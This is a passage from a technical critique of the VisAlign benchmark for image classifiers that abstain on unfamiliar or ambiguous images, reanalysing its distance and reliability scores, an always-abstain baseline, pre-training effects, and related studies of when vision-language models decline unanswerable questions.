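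That is very little data for networks of this size. When they had to name an animal in every image, the networks correctly classified only 63% (ViT) to 78% (DenseNet) of the Must-Act images. Many of the errors below therefore come from weak classifiers as well as a failure to abstain.

### Eight ways to abstain

Lee and colleagues chose abstention functions that work with any network, need no out-of-distribution images during training and need no second model. The functions use three kinds of evidence:

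- **Output entropy.** Entropy is 0 when a network puts all its probability on one animal and highest when it spreads the probability evenly over all ten. Softmax Probability treats high entropy as a reason to abstain. Adjusted Softmax Probability does the same after rescaling the network's scores and slightly altering the image.
- **Distance in feature space.** Before it names an animal, a network converts the image into a list of numbers called features. Nearest-neighbour abstention uses the distance to the most similar training images. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class average and allows for how widely the class is spread. TAPUDD uses clusters in the training data instead of classes, and OpenMax uses the average for the relevant class.
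- **Repeated predictions.** MC-Dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Deep Ensemble runs all five trained copies. Both average the entropies of the predictions.

Some of these functions produce numbers outside the range from 0 to 1, so the authors rescaled them with a small extra dataset collected in the same way as the test set. This gave the functions some help that a developer may not have, because the extra images show what values to expect from trucks, drawings and damaged photographs.

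Of the 40 combinations of network and abstention method, 12 never abstained, including every network with Adjusted Softmax Probability or MC-Dropout. The abstention probabilities of these 12 never passed the threshold, so a lower threshold might have given quite different decisions.

### The paper reads its results backwards

The table gives the distances for Swin Transformer with two of the functions. Lower is better. The last column, which is not in the paper, is for a hypothetical model that always abstains.

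| Category | Entropy | Nearest neighbours | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain photographs | 0.106 | 0.370 | 1 |
| 2. Odd backgrounds | 0.362 | 0.580 | 1 |
| 3. Adversarial noise | 0.221 | 0.456 | 1 |
| 4. Unrelated objects | 0.793 | 0.549 | 0 |
| 5. Mixed animals | 0.828 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 6. Close relatives | 0.800 | 0.545 | 0 |
| 7. Drawings and sculptures | 0.829 | 0.554 | 0 |
| 8. Cropped or corrupted | 0.625 | 0.543 | about 0.5 |
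| Average | 0.571 | 0.523 | about 0.44 |

With entropy, Swin's distance on plain photographs corresponds to a probability of about 98% on the right animal, but its distance on unrelated objects corresponds to only 14% on abstention. Using nearest neighbours instead raises the abstention figure to about 49% but lowers the figure for the right animal to about 74%.

Lee and colleagues report the opposite, in both the paper and their slides: that distance-based functions align better on Must-Act images and entropy-based ones on Must-Abstain images. They probably read a larger distance as a better score. They also try to explain the pattern, suggesting for example that a single familiar feature can bring an unfamiliar object close to a known class. That may well happen, but their results don't show the pattern they are explaining.

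The evidence for this correction is stronger for Must-Act than for Must-Abstain. Plain entropy beat nearest neighbours, the Mahalanobis detector and TAPUDD in all 45 comparisons across the five networks and three Must-Act categories. On the Must-Abstain categories, whose images a model should decline to classify, nearest neighbours beat entropy in all 20 comparisons, but the Mahalanobis detector did so in only 15 and TAPUDD in nine.

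The paper also says that most distances on the Uncertain images are between 0.5 and 0.6, although 29 of the 40 are above 0.6. The results do support its claim that the abstention function matters more than the network. Switching functions changes a network's average distance by 0.13 to 0.16, while switching networks under a given function changes it by 0.04 to 0.13.

In the category scores, odd backgrounds were harder than adversarial noise for all 40 combinations. The networks may have relied on the usual backgrounds, or the generated images may look different from the photographs they trained on. Close relatives were barely harder than unrelated objects, although the authors intended them as a harder version. Swin with entropy was about as bad at abstaining on a truck as on a donkey, which suggests that it could not usefully detect in either case that the image fit none of its classes.

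### A model that declines everything

A model that always abstains has a distance of 1 in the three Must-Act categories and 0 in the four Must-Abstain categories. Its distance on the Uncertain images cannot exceed 1, so its average is at most (3 + 1)/8 = 0.5. The actual average is probably about 0.44, because most workers declined to name roughly half of the Uncertain images. Even 0.5 is better than all 40 published averages.

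The same model gets a reliability score of about 500, with 400 points from the Must-Abstain images and about 100 from the Uncertain ones. It never gives a wrong name, so the penalty c for wrong names doesn't affect its score. With no penalty, only Swin with nearest neighbours scores higher, at 526. That combination gives 257 wrong names, so a penalty of just over 0.1 points for each would put it behind.

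The always-abstain model also meets the paper's minimum standard, a total score of at least 0, at every penalty, even though nobody would want to use it. No tested combination meets that standard at c = 450 or 900. Lee and colleagues partly recognise this problem, noting that at the highest penalty, declining every Must-Act image counts as more reliable than making a single mistake. But they interpret the negative scores as a sign that current models are not safe enough to deploy, and they do not report what an always-abstain model would score.

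A developer could make any of these networks match the baseline by lowering the abstention threshold until the network declined every image. The comparison therefore shows that an average distance near 0.5 is easy to reach on this test, not that the networks had learned nothing.

### Pre-training on ImageNet

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks already trained on ImageNet. They kept those weights fixed and trained only a new final layer on the ten animals. ViT improved the most, and its distances with entropy were as follows.

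| Category | Without pre-training | With pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain photographs | 0.261 | 0.064 |
| 2. Odd backgrounds | 0.556 | 0.107 |
| 3. Adversarial noise | 0.367 | 0.085 |
| 4. Unrelated objects | 0.793 | 0.211 |
| 5. Mixed animals | 0.808 | 0.760 |
| 6. Close relatives | 0.787 | 0.439 |
| 7. Drawings and sculptures | 0.792 | 0.650 |
| 8. Cropped or corrupted | 0.671 | 0.262 |
| Average | 0.629 | 0.322 |

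The pre-trained ViT clearly scored better on distance than a model that always abstains. Without abstention, it also named the animal correctly in 390 of the roughly 400 Must-Act images, up from 253.

Prior exposure may explain part of the large gain on unrelated objects. Many of those pictures come from ImageNet, so the network had already learned to tell trucks and guitars from animals, and it may have seen some of the test images. It barely improved on the mixed animals, which were newly generated. But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the odd backgrounds were also generated and the distance on them fell by four fifths. Mixed animals are also harder because they contain real parts of the animals the network should name. Testing with photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes would help separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty.

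VisAlign concludes that the benefit of pre-training depends on the architecture, because DenseNet's average with entropy got worse with pre-training, from 0.562 to 0.643. The spread between runs suggests a simpler cause, which is that some pre-trained runs worked and others failed almost completely. On plain photographs, the pre-trained DenseNet had a mean distance of 0.535 and a standard deviation of 0.375 over five runs, while the standard deviation without pre-training was 0.017. ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer have similar spreads, so their averages are weak evidence of what the architectures can do.

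Pre-training without labels helped much less. Lee and colleagues tried SimCLR and BYOL, which teach a network to recognise two altered versions of one picture as the same picture. For Swin with entropy, the average distance improved from 0.571 to 0.555. The published distances and standard deviations for this combination are identical for the two methods in every category, so one set may be a copying error.

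On the reliability score, the best pre-trained models beat the always-abstain baseline only when the penalty for a mistake, c, is small. Swin with nearest neighbours made the best decision 732 times and gave a wrong name 76 times, so it scores 732 − 76c, which is higher than the baseline's 500 as long as c is below about 3. No other published combination beats the baseline at a higher penalty, though an abstention threshold tuned to the penalty could do better.

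### Does a smaller distance mean a safer model?

Lee and colleagues plot average distance against the reliability score at c = 900 and report a strong correlation. They say this proves that visual alignment can serve as a proxy for reliability, which would support their preprint's broader claim about safety.

A model's distance and its number of wrong names are correlated. The paper gives no coefficient, but the 40 published pairs of values yield about 0.87. Some correlation is almost guaranteed, because both measures come from the same eleven probabilities on the same 900 images, with nearly the same labels. For example, a model that puts more probability on abstention for a truck gets a smaller distance and is also less likely to call the truck a zebra.

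The visual alignment distance can also mislead someone choosing between two good models. The pre-trained ViT has a much smaller distance with entropy (0.322) than with nearest neighbours (0.460), so a developer who chose by visual alignment would pick entropy. But the model gave 174 wrong names with entropy and 66 with nearest neighbours. The reliability scores are 710 − 174c and 639 − 66c, where c is the penalty for a wrong name, so nearest neighbours is the better choice whenever c is more than about two thirds of a point.

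The two measures give different results because the distance is smaller when a model is confident on easy images. With nearest neighbours, the ViT put only about 70% of its probability on the right animal in plain photographs. That greatly increases its distance but does not change the decision to name the animal. The entropy version was nearly certain on those photographs, but it too often named things it should have declined to name. At most about ten of its 174 errors can be on Must-Act images, since it misnamed only about that many when it never abstained.

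A stronger test of the safety claim would need an outcome from outside VisAlign. For example, researchers could measure whether models with smaller distances make fewer harmful mistakes on wildlife camera images, after tuning each model's threshold to how harmful a mistake would be. The published experiments don't include such a test. VisAlign would detect a system that confidently names an animal in a black image, which is dangerous behavior. That is a reasonable argument for using the test to find particular failures, which is a weaker claim than that the score measures safety.

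### Model uncertainty and human disagreement

The Uncertain images are based on the idea that a model should be unsure where people disagree. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested how far ordinary classifiers do this. They fine-tuned eight pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10H, the small photographs with many human labels, and on FER+, a set of faces labelled by emotion. They compared the entropy of each network's output with the entropy of the human votes. The rank correlations were 0.24 to 0.35 for the photographs and 0.42 to 0.55 for the faces, where 1 means both entropies rank the images in the same order.

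On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks gave the same answer while the human raters were divided. This figure overstates the problem, because about 51 people rated each image and a single stray vote counts as division. If each rater slipped on 1% of images, about 40% of perfectly clear images would have at least one stray vote. A majority of the networks was wrong on only eight of these 5,044 images. Singh and Pakrashi reply that a user usually doesn't know the right answer and relies on the model's uncertainty to decide when to ask a person. The correlations are better evidence that entropy is a poor guide to human doubt, because they don't depend on counting single votes in this way.

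In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures that change gradually from a duck to a rabbit. Eight classifiers generally switched from one answer to the other more abruptly than people did, and at a different point in the series. People had to choose one of the two animals, so the experiment does not cover abstention. But a model that switches abruptly will be overconfident on the images in between, and VisAlign's distance measure penalises that overconfidence.

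Training can reduce the mismatch. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) compared models with people at picking the odd one out of three images. Models trained to match human judgments came substantially closer to people's uncertainty. The weak correlations therefore seem more likely to result from ordinary training than from a fixed limit of neural networks.

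### Vision-language models

VisAlign's dataset page lists no leaderboard scores, and there seem to be no published VisAlign results for recent vision-language models. These models respond in words to questions about images and can decline to answer without a separate abstention function. Other tests show how they behave when an image does not contain the answer.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) made answerable questions unanswerable, for example by masking or blurring part of an image. On science questions with ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen 2.5 declined 4.0% and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. Instructions that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised these rates to about 42% for Claude, 18% for Qwen and 37% for GPT-5, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points.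 Much of the original failure was therefore a tendency to answer anyway, which better instructions could partly fix.

Damaged images, the cases closest to VisAlign's Uncertain images, remained difficult. With the stricter instructions and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 79% of questions whose wording made them impossible to answer, but only 43% when the image was blurred, dark or partly covered and 26% when part of it was masked or cropped away. *MoHoBench* (2025) also found that models tend to answer even when an image is severely degraded.

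A model may also detect the problem and answer anyway. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested 11 models on questions about unedited photographs. When asked simply to answer, the eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the three closed models 16.3%. When asked whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%, but they also rejected about 23% and 32% of the answerable ones, respectively.

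A VisAlign score for such a model would therefore depend on the prompt. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction's effect depends on its position. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals by 30 percentage points when placed before the question and by 45 when placed after it. Two InternVL3 models responded more strongly when the instruction came first. Suresh and colleagues also note that a refusal does not prove that a model detected that evidence was missing, since it may refuse for another reason or without stating one.

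The always-abstain problem also appears in *VisionTrap* (2025), where the model LLaVA correctly declined 96.7% of unanswerable questions but also marked almost all the answerable ones as unanswerable. The MM-UPD benchmark avoids rewarding this by pairing each answerable question with an unanswerable variant. *Dr. No* (2026) describes the benchmark's "dual accuracy" as giving a model credit only if it answers the first and declines the second.

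VisAlign could add a similar score using images it already has. It could pair an image of a donkey with one of a zebra, and a photograph too dark to recognise with the clear original. A model that declined every image would then score 0.
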